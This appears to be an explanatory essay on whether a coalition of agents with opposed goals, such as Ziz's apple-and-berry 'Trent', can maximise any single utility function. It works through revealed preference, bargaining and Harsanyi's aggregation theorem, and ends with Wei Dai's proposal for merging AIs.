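# Why a coalition of agents with opposed goals can fail to maximise any combined utility function

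## What it means for a group to maximise a utility function

*Treaties vs Fusion*, a blog post about how agents with different aims can act together, describes two agents who share one dollar. One wants only apples, as many as possible, and the other wants only berries. Together they form a coalition, which is a group of agents with their own goals who act through one shared decision or budget. Decision theory describes a consistent chooser by a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that the chooser always picks an available outcome with the highest number. The first agent's utility is the number of apples, and the second's is the number of berries. Does the coalition have a utility function too? It does if an observer who sees only what it buys at many different prices, and doesn't know it has two members, could always find a single utility function that accounts for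 the purchases.

### Numbers that stand for choices

A menu is the set of options available in one choice. For choices without risk, lecture notes from Columbia University give the standard definition: a utility function u rationalises someone's choices if, for every menu, the options that person chooses are exactly those with the highest u. The same function must work for every menu, because any choices could be rationalised if u could change from one menu to the next.

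The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, with a finite number of options, some utility function represents a ranking if and only if the ranking is complete (it compares any two options) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). Numbering the options from worst to best gives such a function. With infinitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking can still lack a utility function. The usual example is a lexicographic ranking, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Choice, Preference, and Utility* defines as maximising one component and using the other only to break ties. A coalition would choose this way if it gave apples absolute priority over berries and bought both by weight, down to any fraction of a gram. A utility function would need a separate interval of the number line for each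 weight of apples, to hold the different weights of berries, and there are too many weights for the intervals to fit without overlapping. If fruit comes only in whole pieces, a utility function does exist. For a apples and b berries, a − 1/(b + 1) ranks the baskets correctly.

Without risk the numbers carry nothing except order, and order is too little to judge a gamble by. An even gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even gamble between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Replace the 5 by a 10, which leaves the order of the options as it was, and the comparison flips. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in 1944 by having the chooser rank lotteries, that is, options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that a ranking of lotteries amounts to maximising expected utility (each outcome's utility times its probability, added up)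 if and only if it meets four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the same chance of some other lottery C dilutes both.

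For groups, the contested axiom is independence. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* gives a whole economy as an example of a group that violates it.

The encyclopedia shows how lotteries yield a scale. A traveller ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If they get 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must get 4. Both scales describe the same traveller, and so does any other that comes from multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. This freedom is a problem for a coalition of two, because the members' choices don't determine how to weight their utilities when adding them. Multiplying one member's utilities by ten changes none of that member's choices, but it gives that member ten times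 as much weight in the sum.

### Description and motive

A utility function in this sense summarises choices, and the chooser need not have it in mind. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order, hires the first who is good enough, and takes the last one if nobody is. She never looks for the best candidate, yet she always hires the applicant who comes highest in one fixed ranking: the good-enough candidates in alphabetical order, followed by the rest in reverse alphabetical order.

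A clear and sensible rule for choosing can also fail to match any ranking of the options. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, a person always takes the middle option. Given five political candidates ordered from left to right, this person picks the third. Given only the third, fourth and fifth, the same person picks the fourth. No ranking of the candidates fits both choices, because the person's choice between the third and fourth reverses when the first two are removed.

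An institution has no mental states, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats an institution's preferences as something observers reconstruct from its choices. A group could therefore have a utility function that none of its members holds, and a charter or agreed rule does not show that it has one.

### Reversals and ties

The chooser of middle options commits a reversal, which means choosing x alone when y was available and, from another menu, y alone when x was available. A reversal needs only three options. In an example from the same entry, a dinner guest, Erna, can take the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. If some function u rationalised both choices, the smaller menu would require u(nothing) > u(apple) and the larger one u(apple) > u(nothing),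 which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for any function that gives each option the same number on every menu, whatever its scale, weights or curvature.

A cycle of choices also rules out a utility function. Someone who takes a over b, b over c, and c over a would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which is impossible, even though no two of these choices reverse each other. If all three options are offered together, a reversal must appear, because whichever option this person takes is one they rejected for another in a pair. Osborne and Rubinstein count 24 ways of assigning a single choice to every menu that three options allow, and only six of them fit a ranking.

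For a coalition that shops, each menu is a budget, meaning everything it can afford at the going prices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* puts the test in those terms. Suppose a buyer has $9. With apples at $1 and berries at $2, the buyer takes 1 apple and 4 berries, which costs the full $9, though 4 apples and 1 berry would have cost only $6. With the prices swapped, the buyer takes the 4 apples and 1 berry, again for $9, though the other basket would now have cost $6. That is a reversal. (Nor can the buyer plead that the two baskets are equally good, if more fruit is always better: the rejected basket would have left $3 for extra fruit.)

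The word "alone" in the definition of a reversal matters because Erna could take either the apple or nothing on any occasion without contradiction if she considered them equally good. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a function that gives every option the same number is consistent with whatever anyone picks, so they require the chosen option to be the only best one. The Columbia definition instead uses the set of all options the chooser would be content with, and the function's best options must be exactly that set. A constant function then fits only a chooser who would accept anything.

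The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out reversals and also constrains ties. If x is among the options chosen from a menu that contains y, then x must also be among those chosen from any other menu that contains x and from which y is chosen. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) gives a case that breaks the axiom without any reversal. A traveller chooses Amsterdam over Brussels, would accept either Brussels or Korea, would accept either Amsterdam or Korea, and from all three would accept Amsterdam or Korea. No utility function fits these choices, because it would have to rank Brussels equal to Korea, Korea equal to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam above Brussels.

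A coalition can easily make exactly the same choices as Schenone's traveller. This happens if one member ranks Amsterdam first, Brussels second and Korea last, the other ranks Korea first, Amsterdam second and Brussels last, and they reject a destination only when both prefer another that is available. The ties here come from disagreement, and the *Supplement to Preferences* describes how to tell such ties from true indifference by adding a small bonus to one of the tied options. An indifferent chooser takes the improved option, while a chooser who cannot compare the two may still accept either.

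### Two kinds of opposed goals

Two members of a coalition are strictly opposed when one's gain is always the other's loss. If one member's utility is u, then with suitably matched scales the other's is c − u for some constant c. Their equally weighted sum is u + (c − u) = c for every option, so maximising it rules nothing out. Unequal weights v and w give vu + w(c − u) = (v − w)u + wc, which is highest where the member with the larger weight does best. So no weighted sum of strictly opposed utilities singles out a compromise.

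The fruit lovers compete for a common resource, which is a milder conflict than strict opposition. The apple lover objects only to the money spent on berries, not to the berries themselves. With a second dollar, both could do better, whereas strict opponents can never both gain. The two kinds of conflict are hard to tell apart when the fruits cost the same. If both cost ten cents and the coalition spends the whole dollar, it gets ten pieces of fruit however it divides the money, so apples plus berries is constant, but only because the prices are equal. If apples cost five cents instead, the sum ranges from 10, when all the money goes on berries, to 20, when it all goes on apples.

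The way such a coalition bargains can still introduce strict opposition. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post on bargaining theory, discusses solutions that derive the parties' payoffs from imagined contests between two camps, each trying to maximise its own utility minus the other's. Those two objectives always add up to zero, even when the parties' actual goals compete without being strictly opposed.

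### Holdings, totals and the disagreement point

Holdings are the amounts of each good that exist before the coalition makes its next choice, such as 3 apples and 1 berry. Totals are holdings plus what the coalition has just bought. If it spends its dollar on 5 apples and 5 berries at ten cents each, the totals are 8 apples and 6 berries.

A plan is dominated when another available plan is better for some member and worse for none. Buying 5 apples and 4 berries and losing the last dime is dominated, because the group could have bought 5 of each. Buying 5 of each is not dominated by buying 6 apples and 4 berries, because the berry lover would get one less berry.

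The disagreement point is what each member gets if they strike no bargain. Suppose that without a deal the two would fight over the dollar, waste 40 cents of it, and come away with 30 cents each. The disagreement point is then 3 apples for one and 3 berries for the other, and neither has a reason to accept less. That leaves every division from 3 apples and 7 berries to 7 apples and 3 berries, none of which dominates another. Now suppose the apple lover becomes the stronger fighter and could come away with 60 cents, so 5 apples is no longer enough. The menu of purchases is the same as before, but the agreed purchase may well change. Because the fight that explains the change never takes place, an observer who saw only menus and purchases would record two different choices from the same menu.

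Reversals can occur even when the disagreement point stays fixed. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell a case from the game theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. An arbitrator settles a dispute at an outcome s. Then some outcomes that would have given one party more become unavailable, but s remains available. That party would now get its best available result at s, while the other would still fall short of its own. The arbitrator therefore moves to a different outcome, which was available all along, so that both parties fall somewhat short.

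### What the function is allowed to mention

The arbitrator's decisions are not necessarily confused. They depend on how far each party falls short of its best available result, and a utility function that took those shortfalls into account might fit them. Erna's reversal also disappears if "the last piece of fruit" and "an apple from a basket that also holds an orange" count as different options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues generalise this by including in each option whatever features of the menu matter to the chooser. They also consider the extreme case, in which every option includes the whole menu. No option can then appear in two menus, so reversals are logically impossible whatever the chooser does, and an observer can learn nothing from their absence.

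The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory raises the same worry about expected utility, that no behaviour can fail the standard if outcomes may be redescribed in any way. Some theorists respond by restricting which differences between outcomes may count. Others accept the result and use the theory only to organise what is known of an agent's beliefs and desires. The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, goes further and argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without appealing to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

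"The coalition maximises some function" is therefore a nearly empty statement until somebody specifies the function's domain, the list of things it takes as input. For the fruit lovers, the natural domain is the final totals of apples and berries, because one cares only about the number of apples and the other only about the number of berries. Neither cares about prices, what else was on the menu, or who won the argument over the dollar.

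## The fixed split between apples and berries, and why no function of the totals explains it

The argument that some coalitions have no utility function over those totals comes from *Treaties vs Fusion*, a post by the pseudonymous Ziz on the blog Sinceriously. The post probably dates from February 2018 or earlier, because people were already linking to *Two Coordination Styles*, an essay that borrows Ziz's terms, on 14 February. An update note on the post is dated 22 April 2018. Ziz makes the argument in a few sentences, without algebra. Written out in full, it rules out more functions than the post mentions.

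### Trent's dollar

Ziz imagines the coalition as a single person, Trent, with the apple lover and the berry lover as his subagents. Fifty cents buys either 1,000 apples or one berry. Trent spends half his dollar on each and gets 1,000 apples and one berry. He could have had 2,000 apples by giving up the berry, but the berry lover would not trade one berry for any number of apples. If the prices were swapped, Trent would still split the dollar evenly and get 1,000 berries and one apple.

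Trent follows a fixed split, an agreement to spend a set share of every budget on each member's goal, whatever the holdings and prices. Ziz calls this kind of coalition a treaty. The alternative is a merged maximiser, which Ziz calls a fusion. This is a single agent that replaces the coalition and maximises one combined utility function, and Ziz thinks both members could expect to gain from the change. The treaty still beats open conflict, because once the apple lover has its 1,000 apples, it doesn't try to seize control on the way to the berry store. Each member regards the other's half of the money as wasted. Ziz wants to know whether the purchase is also wasteful by some standard of Trent's own, which would require Trent to have a utility function.

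The argument rests on three premises. First, each member values every additional fruit equally, however many it already has. Second, bargaining power sets the members' shares of the money, regardless of how much fruit those shares buy. Third, Trent's holdings have no effect on what he buys. Ziz defends the third premise by arguing that each member can threaten only what it could do from now on, so the fruit already in the cupboard does not affect the bargaining.

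### Why a weighted sum fails

The simplest candidate for Trent's utility function is a weighted sum, va + wb for a apples and b berries, with positive constants v and w. If an apple costs p and a berry costs q, a dollar spent on apples adds v/p to the sum and a dollar spent on berries adds w/q. Unless these amounts are equal, the sum is highest when all the money goes to one fruit.

In Trent's shop a dollar buys 2,000 apples or two berries, and Trent spends half on each, buying 1,000 apples and one berry. A weighted sum of apples and berries is highest at 2,000 apples if a berry has less than 1,000 times the weight of an apple, and at two berries if it has more. Trent's purchase maximises the sum only if the ratio is exactly 1,000, and then every other way of spending the dollar does equally well. If the price of apples rises so that fifty cents buys only 900, the sum with those same weights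 is highest at two berries and no apples, but Trent buys 900 apples and one berry.

Uncertainty about the weights does not explain the fixed split. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* analyses the case of a donor who divides money between causes without knowing which does more good per dollar. The expected value of a linear function is also linear, so a donor who maximises it gives everything to the cause with the highest expected good per dollar.

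Fixed splits are nevertheless common among donors, and Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, explains how an outsider could show that one is inconsistent. The outsider compares the last grant that one cause's budget covers with the first grant of equal size that the other cause's budget doesn't. In Sempere's example, a foundation measures progress on its two causes in "greens" and "reds". It funds a grant worth 10 greens and turns down one worth 2 reds, so a green must be worth more than 0.2 reds. It also funds a grant worth 3 reds and turns down one worth 5 greens, so a green must be worth less than 0.6 reds. The next year brings worse green projects and better red ones, but the budgets stay the same. If the foundation now funds a grant worth 2 greens and turns down one worth 3 reds, a green must be worth more than 1.5 reds, which contradicts the previous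 year's range.

Sempere had in mind the foundation Open Philanthropy, which wrote in 2017 that it would drop its single benchmark for grants and give each "bucket" of capital its own standards. Sempere expects that its scheme was more sophisticated than the simple fixed split, and concedes that nobody can yet estimate the value of progress in such different causes well enough to compare them properly.

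The argument also doesn't rule out utility functions with diminishing returns. A green might be worth more in the second year because the foundation has achieved fewer of them, just as a first apple can be worth more than a tenth. Such a function has no constant exchange rate, so a changing rate is no evidence against it, and ruling it out takes a different proof.

### A reversal with two purchases

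Ziz anticipates the suggestion of using bending functions and argues that they fail too, because Trent's behaviour "doesn't depend on how many apples and berries Trent already has". A small example proves this. Suppose both fruits cost $1, the shop sells any fraction of a fruit, and Trent divides his money equally between the two. Let (a, b) stand for totals of a apples and b berries.

With no fruit and $2, Trent buys one of each and reaches (1, 1). With one apple already in hand and $1, he buys half of each and reaches (1.5, 0.5). Each time, he could have reached the other total instead, by spending $1.50 on apples and $0.50 on berries in the first case, or the whole dollar on a berry in the second. No utility function U of the totals can make each choice the only best one, because it would need both U(1, 1) > U(1.5, 0.5) and U(1.5, 0.5) > U(1, 1).

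The proof assumes nothing about the shape of U, which may have jumps and need not be the sum of a part for apples and a part for berries. Doubling every amount gives the same contradiction without cutting any fruit. Starting with $4 and no fruit then leads to (2, 2), while starting with $2 and two apples leads to (3, 1).

Someone who maximises √a + √b, so that each further apple adds less than the one before, also buys one of each when starting with $2 and no fruit. Unlike Trent, this person spends the whole dollar on berries when starting with one apple and $1, ending up with (1, 1) again. Any maximiser whose single best choice from $2 is (1, 1) must do the same. This is because every combination that can be reached from one apple and $1 can also be reached from $2, and (1, 1) is still among them, so it is still the best choice.

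The coalition's own earlier purchases can also produce a reversal, even though an equal split would never leave it with one apple and no berries unless somebody gave it the apple or it had eaten its berries. Suppose it starts with nothing and spends $4 when apples cost fifty cents and berries cost $1. It gets four apples and two berries. Later both fruits cost $1, and it spends another $4 to reach (6, 4). If it had come to the later market with no fruit and $10, it would have reached (5, 5). It could have afforded either total in both situations.

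The shares need not be equal either. If the apple lover gets 30 per cent of the money, a coalition that starts with $10 and no fruit ends up with (3, 7). If it starts with $7 and three apples, it ends up with (5.1, 4.9), although it could still have bought its way to (3, 7). Whether the shares come from bargaining power, a founding charter or a coin toss, the purchases are the same and so is the reversal. The proof fails only if one member gets all the money, because the coalition then maximises that member's fruit.

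### What happens when ties are allowed

Trent's defender can reply that (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5) are equally good and that Trent merely picks one. This reply works at these prices because, when both fruits cost $1, a + b is the same for every way of spending a given sum. All of Trent's purchases are therefore consistent with maximising a + b.

Once prices vary, the reply no longer works. Suppose Trent has four apples and $6, and both fruits cost $1. He buys three of each and reaches (7, 3). He could have reached (4, 5) by buying five berries for $5. On another day he has three berries and $8, and apples cost $1 while berries cost $2. He buys four apples and two berries and reaches (4, 5). He could have reached (7, 3) by buying seven apples for $7. Each time, the totals he passed over would have left him $1 for more fruit. So if more fruit is always better, (7, 3) must be both strictly better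 and strictly worse than (4, 5).

The condition that more is better has to come from outside the data. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah impose such a condition in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) to exclude the constant function. Their survey starts from Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the consumer bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. Afriat showed that a finite record of purchases fits some continuous and strictly increasing utility function exactly when these relations never form a cycle with a strict step. Trent's two purchases form a cycle in which both steps are strict.

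Afriat's consumers start with no holdings, whereas Trent already has fruit that he can't sell, so his menus have a different shape from theirs. The easy half of the theorem still applies to him, because it requires only that the dollar left over would have bought him something. The difficult half, which constructs a utility function when there is no cycle, isn't needed here.

If we drop the requirement that more is better, and ask only that U never give an available option a higher utility than the one Trent chose, then U exists, but we can learn almost nothing from it. Let both prices be $1 again, and let (a, b) be any totals that include some of each fruit. Trent reaches (a, b) if he starts with (a − t, b − t), for some amount t, and has $2t to spend. With the same money he could have reached any point on the line from (a + t, b − t) to (a − t, b + t). So (a, b) is the midpoint of this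 segment of the budget line, and no point on the segment has a higher utility than (a, b).

The same holds for every other point on that budget line, apart from the two ends, where one fruit is missing. Each is the chosen midpoint of a segment of its own. If two points are close enough together, each lies in the other's segment, so each is at least as good as the other and they tie. Points further apart are linked by a chain of close ones, so the entire line ties. Three purchases in whole fruit, all at $1 apiece, show a chain of this kind:

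| Holdings | Budget | Totals Trent reaches | Totals he could have reached instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | $8 | (4, 4) | (1, 7) |
| (0, 6) | $2 | (1, 7) | (2, 6) |
| (0, 4) | $4 | (2, 6) | (4, 4) |

From top to bottom, the rows imply that (4, 4) is at least as good as (1, 7), that (1, 7) is at least as good as (2, 6), and that (2, 6) is at least as good as (4, 4). All three must therefore have the same utility.

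Now let berries cost $2 while apples stay at $1. An equal division of the money again lands Trent on the midpoint of a segment, this time of a line on which a + 2b is constant, and the same reasoning makes everything on that line tie. The totals (1, 7) and (5, 5) lie on one such line, since 1 + 14 = 5 + 10. But (1, 7) already ties with (4, 4), so five of each fruit can be no better than four of each, even though both members prefer it. Zigzags between the two sets of lines, in smaller steps where a large one would run off the edge, connect any two baskets that contain some of each fruit. (With unequal shares Trent's choice is no longer the midpoint, but it still lies inside its segment, and the proof goes through.)

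On a graph with apples along one axis and berries along the other, U is therefore constant everywhere inside the quadrant. The only baskets it can rank lower are those on the axes, where one fruit is missing. If it does, it predicts that Trent won't leave himself without apples or without berries, but it doesn't predict how he chooses between baskets that contain both.

### A coalition that always starts with nothing

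In the proofs, Trent's holdings changed from one purchase to the next. If he instead eats all his fruit before every trip to the shop, his behaviour maximises a utility function, the product of the totals, ab.

To see why, suppose he has m dollars and spends pa on apples and qb on berries. The product of these amounts is pq × ab. He can't change p or q, so he maximises ab by maximising this product. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so he spends m/2 on each fruit whatever the prices. Similarly, spending 30% on apples and 70% on berries maximises a^0.3 × b^0.7. Economists call functions of this form Cobb–Douglas.

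Even Trent's refusal to buy 2,000 apples makes sense by this standard. His 1,000 apples and one berry have a product of 1,000, while 2,000 apples and no berries have a product of zero. Moving ten cents from berries to apples would give him 1,200 apples and 0.8 berries, with a product of 960.

An observer who saw only this hungry Trent, at however many prices, would conclude that he had a utility function over totals. Neither opposed goals nor a division of money that ignores prices is enough to rule one out. But when Trent starts with one apple and a dollar, the product is highest at (1, 1), where it equals 1, and he goes to (1.5, 0.5), where it equals 0.75. No informative function of the totals can explain his choices because he ignores what he already holds, and an observer can detect this only by varying what he starts with.

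An agent maximising the product would divide the value of everything it owned, including the apple at its market price, while Trent divides only the new money. Similarly, one investor might put half of each month's savings into bonds, while another might buy whichever asset keeps half of the whole portfolio in bonds. They make the same purchases in the first month but can differ in every month after that.

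### Whether holdings stay out of the bargain

Ziz infers indifference to holdings from the claim that the members bargain with threats about the future. That inference needs further assumptions, which a standard model of bargaining makes visible. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) summarises John Nash's rule, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. The product may be weighted in one party's favour.

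Suppose that if Trent's members fail to agree they lose the money but keep their fruit. The disagreement point is then the holdings, and what remains after subtracting it is just the fruit they buy. Nash's rule maximises the product of the two purchases, which means half the money for each member however much fruit is in the cupboard. Here Ziz's premise holds exactly. (Trent then maximises a function of his purchases, but that is not a function of his totals.)

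Suppose instead that a quarrel would also destroy the fruit, leaving each member with nothing. The rule then has nothing to subtract, so it maximises the product of the totals. With one apple and $1, the coalition goes to (1, 1), because the apple lover has an apple to lose and gives way on the new money. The members, their goals and the bargaining rule are unchanged, yet this coalition has an informative utility function over totals.

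The premise that every extra fruit is worth the same also matters here, though the reversal didn't use it. Consider again the case in which the members would keep their fruit, but with utilities √a and √b. With one apple and $1, Nash's rule gives the apple lover about 64 cents. With no fruit and $1, it gives each member 50 cents. So when extra fruit is worth less to a member who has plenty, holdings affect the bargain even if nobody can take them away.

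Economists have measured how holdings affect a bargain in the case of strikes. A manufacturer's unsold stock is left over from past production, but it determines how long the firm can keep earning if its workers walk out. *Wage Bargaining, Inventories, and Union Legislation* (Coles and Hildreth, 1996) models wage talks in which the firm holds such a stock. The negotiated wage falls as the stock grows if the firm can sell from it during a strike, but rises with the stock if pickets can blockade deliveries.

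Britain's Employment Acts of 1980 and 1982 restricted effective picketing, so Coles and Hildreth compared wages before and after the change in a panel of firms covering 1972 to 1990. Before 1982, stocks had no significant effect on wages in unionised firms. Afterwards, a 10 per cent larger stock was associated with wages about 1 per cent lower, and the same relation held in non-union firms throughout. In the published paper, Coles and Hildreth (2000) interpret the Acts as changing what the firm could expect without a deal but not its bargaining power, and formal tests supported that interpretation. The other half of the prediction had less support, since wages did not rise significantly with stocks while pickets could still block the gates.

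These findings count against a general rule that holdings are irrelevant because bargaining depends on what the parties can do in the future. A stock of goods can affect what a party is able to do later, and how much it matters depends partly on how long it would last. In *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* (Cramton and Tracy, 1994), the union doesn't know how much the firm is willing to pay, and the cost of a strike to each side changes as inventories and strike funds run out or strikers find temporary jobs. These changes alter the outcome substantially, but the settlement wage depends largely on each side's long-run threats. Fruit that would run out within a week of quarrelling might therefore have little influence on the split.

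Holdings can also be a source of power. Political scientists have studied this in disputes between states, where today's settlement may decide who is stronger tomorrow. Fearon (1996) examines the problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, and Powell (2006) gives the fate of Czechoslovakia during the Munich Crisis as an example. Suppose that Trent's apple lover grows stronger with every apple in store, and that one apple raises its share from 50 to 60 per cent. With one apple and $1, Trent then reaches (1.6, 0.4), which is even further from (1, 1) than the result of the fixed split. So a coalition that takes holdings into account does not necessarily have a utility function over totals. To avoid the reversal in this example, the apple's owner would have to receive none of the dollar.

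A fixed split may survive for a different reason, even where holdings do alter the threats. *Two Coordination Styles* draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who must agree on something settle on an option that stands out. If no boundary between two territories stood out, each side could always demand a little more. A river gives them a place to stop, because whoever breaks that boundary invites the other to do the same. Where there is no landmark, an equal division can serve, since it is simpler than the alternatives. If the split depended on holdings, Trent's members would have much more to argue over, such as whether bruised apples count and at what price. They might keep to half and half because any exception would reopen the whole negotiation. It is therefore plausible that some agreements ignore holdings to keep the rule simple, but Ziz's argument about threats does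 not show that they do.

### Work and play

Ziz applies the model to people who say they need to play so that they can work harder afterwards. On Ziz's account, they behave like a coalition of two subagents, one that wants work and one that wants play, and they have no utility function over work and play alone. The model predicts that they would divide their time as before even if their work began to achieve much more or their games became much more fun.

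In an extreme version of the example, a person works for a future in which the stars are put to good use. A maximiser should consider how many stars there are, the chance that one person's effort decides the outcome, and the chance that the person lives in a simulation and the stars are unreachable. Ziz expects the person to work the same hours regardless. A reader commented that the post made sense of people who claim to value duty, truth, ambition and community all "equally", which had seemed meaningless for things with no common unit. On this model, such people could mean that they give each value an equal share of their effort.

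Ziz offers no data on how people respond to such changes, and the people in the example say instead that they play in order to work better. If so, they have one goal, and play is a means to it. They should then cut back on games that no longer refresh them, whereas under a fixed split their hours of play would stay the same.

Constant hours wouldn't settle the question either. Someone who works eight hours a day and plays for four, whatever each brings in, could be maximising a Cobb–Douglas function of that day's work and play, because each day starts from zero, like Trent with an empty cupboard. A better test is how the person responds to a backlog. After a month of nothing but work, someone who cares about the totals over a year would play more than usual until the balance was restored, while someone with a fixed split would go straight back to eight hours of work and four of play.

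## Adding the members' utilities, and the problem of the coin toss

Trent's shopping involves no risk, because he knows what each dollar will buy. A 1955 theorem shows that if a group also chooses between gambles, obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and never overrules its members when they all agree, it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Trent doesn't contradict the theorem, because his reversals leave him without a consistent ranking of totals, which breaks the axioms even without risk. But if his members want to replace him with a merged maximiser that respects their unanimous wishes, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

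### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) was concerned with ethics and took the group to be a whole society, but the proof works for a group of any size. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) state the premises in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Every member obeys the expected-utility axioms, and so does the group. The group also respects unanimity. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also finds it better, the group does too.

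The proof uses fruit and is easy to adapt to the apple lover and the berry lover. Let W(a, b) be the group's utility for a apples and b berries, with W(0, 0) = 0, and suppose neither member can get more than ten fruits.

Two lotteries each depend on one toss of a fair coin. In the first, heads brings 4 apples and 6 berries, and tails brings nothing. In the second, heads brings the 4 apples and tails brings the 6 berries. Either way, the apple lover has an even chance of 4 apples and the berry lover has an even chance of 6 berries. Both are indifferent between the lotteries, so the group must be too. Since the group ranks lotteries by expected utility, ½W(4, 6) = ½W(4, 0) + ½W(0, 6), and therefore W(4, 6) = W(4, 0) + W(0, 6).

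The apple lover is also indifferent between 4 apples for certain and a 40 per cent chance of 10. If there are no berries in either case, the berry lover is indifferent too, so the group is again indifferent and W(4, 0) = 0.4 × W(10, 0) = 4v, where v is a tenth of W(10, 0). The same reasoning gives W(0, 6) = 6w, where w is a tenth of W(0, 10). So W(4, 6) = 4v + 6w, and for any a apples and b berries, W(a, b) = va + wb.

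The proof assumes that any amount of apples can be combined with any amount of berries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's own proof relied on such an assumption without stating it. Later proofs don't need it, but they use harder algebra, and more than one set of weights may fit.

The signs of the weights depend on which unanimous judgements the group must follow. According to *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* by Danan et al., if the group must only be indifferent whenever all its members are, some weights may be negative, so the group could count one member's gain as a loss. If the group must also find one lottery at least as good as another whenever all its members do, no weight can be negative. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's premise makes every weight positive, because it requires the group to prefer a lottery that is better for one member and worse for none.

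Functions other than the sum can make Trent act against the wishes of both members. One example is the product of the totals, ab, which explained how he shops when he always starts with nothing. Suppose he must choose between four of each fruit for certain and a coin toss between ten apples and ten berries. Each member prefers the toss, because they expect five of their fruit from it rather than four. But the product is 16 if he takes four of each, and zero however the coin lands, so Trent refuses the toss if he maximises the expected product. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a blog post on how an AI might combine everybody's preferences, uses this kind of failure to argue against adding a term for equality to the sum, on the grounds that any such term risks a choice that everyone opposes.

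Trent could avoid overruling his members by multiplying expected apples by expected berries. The toss then scores 5 × 5 = 25 and beats 16. But ten apples for certain and ten berries for certain each score zero, so Trent now ranks the toss between them above both, which no expected-utility maximiser can do.

The unanimity premise is also open to objection. When a gamble affects only the apple lover, the group must judge it as the apple lover does, so it must prefer a 41 per cent chance of ten apples to four for certain. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) argues that this is very problematic because it prevents a society from being more cautious than its members. The objection matters less for a coalition of two, since neither member has reason to want the group to be more cautious than they would be alone.

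### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem proves that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. In the fruit proof, v and w come from how the group itself values giving one member everything and the other nothing. A group can meet the premises with v twice as large as w, or with v equal to w. "Equal weights" has no meaning until somebody sets the scale of each member's utility, because the members' choices don't determine it.

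Harsanyi compared the weights to subjective probabilities. A person who obeys the axioms must act as if they assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even with little evidence, and similarly a group must act as if it could compare one member's gains with another's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with him that the theorem neither presupposes such comparisons nor proves that they make sense. They add that if well-being can be compared, an impartial observer can set the weights by requiring that it not matter who has which level of well-being. The members of a self-interested coalition have no reason to accept impartiality, so they must bargain over the weights.

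The wider debate has mostly been about ethics, namely whether the utilities in the sum measure well-being and whether a society should care how evenly its members share it. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces both disputes to Harsanyi's theorem. A coalition can ignore the dispute about well-being, since its members care about their own utilities whatever those measure, but it can't ignore the dispute about sharing.

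### Two members and a cake

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave an example in 2025 in which no weighted sum of two agents' utilities singles out a compromise. Alice and Bob have ten cakes to share. Each cares only about how much cake they get and values each further cake as much as the last, so they are strictly opposed. A merged agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives Alice all ten cakes if her weight is larger and gives Bob all ten if his is. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the ten cakes gives the same total.

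Those are the only three merged maximisers available, and none of them insists on five cakes each. Ngo considers the indifferent one fragile, because the smallest incentive can tip it. If every cake sent to Alice loses a crumb on the way and Bob's arrive whole, Bob gets all ten. (Whether linear members should mind is a separate matter, since an even chance of ten cakes is worth as much to them as five for certain.)

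The difficulty comes from the straight-line utilities. If each member's utility were the square root of the number of cakes they got, equal weights would give them five cakes each, and doubling Alice's weight would give her eight and Bob two. So a weighted sum can pick out a compromise when each further cake is worth less than the one before, but not when the members exchange utility at a constant rate or when no compromise is available.

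### Paperclips and staples

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, had proposed this kind of merger for AIs. Two AIs that wanted to cooperate could build a third to maximise a weighted average of their utilities, then give it everything they owned. They would need to inspect the new AI only once, during its construction, whereas trading partners must keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. Dai thought a whole society of AIs might merge into one for this reason.

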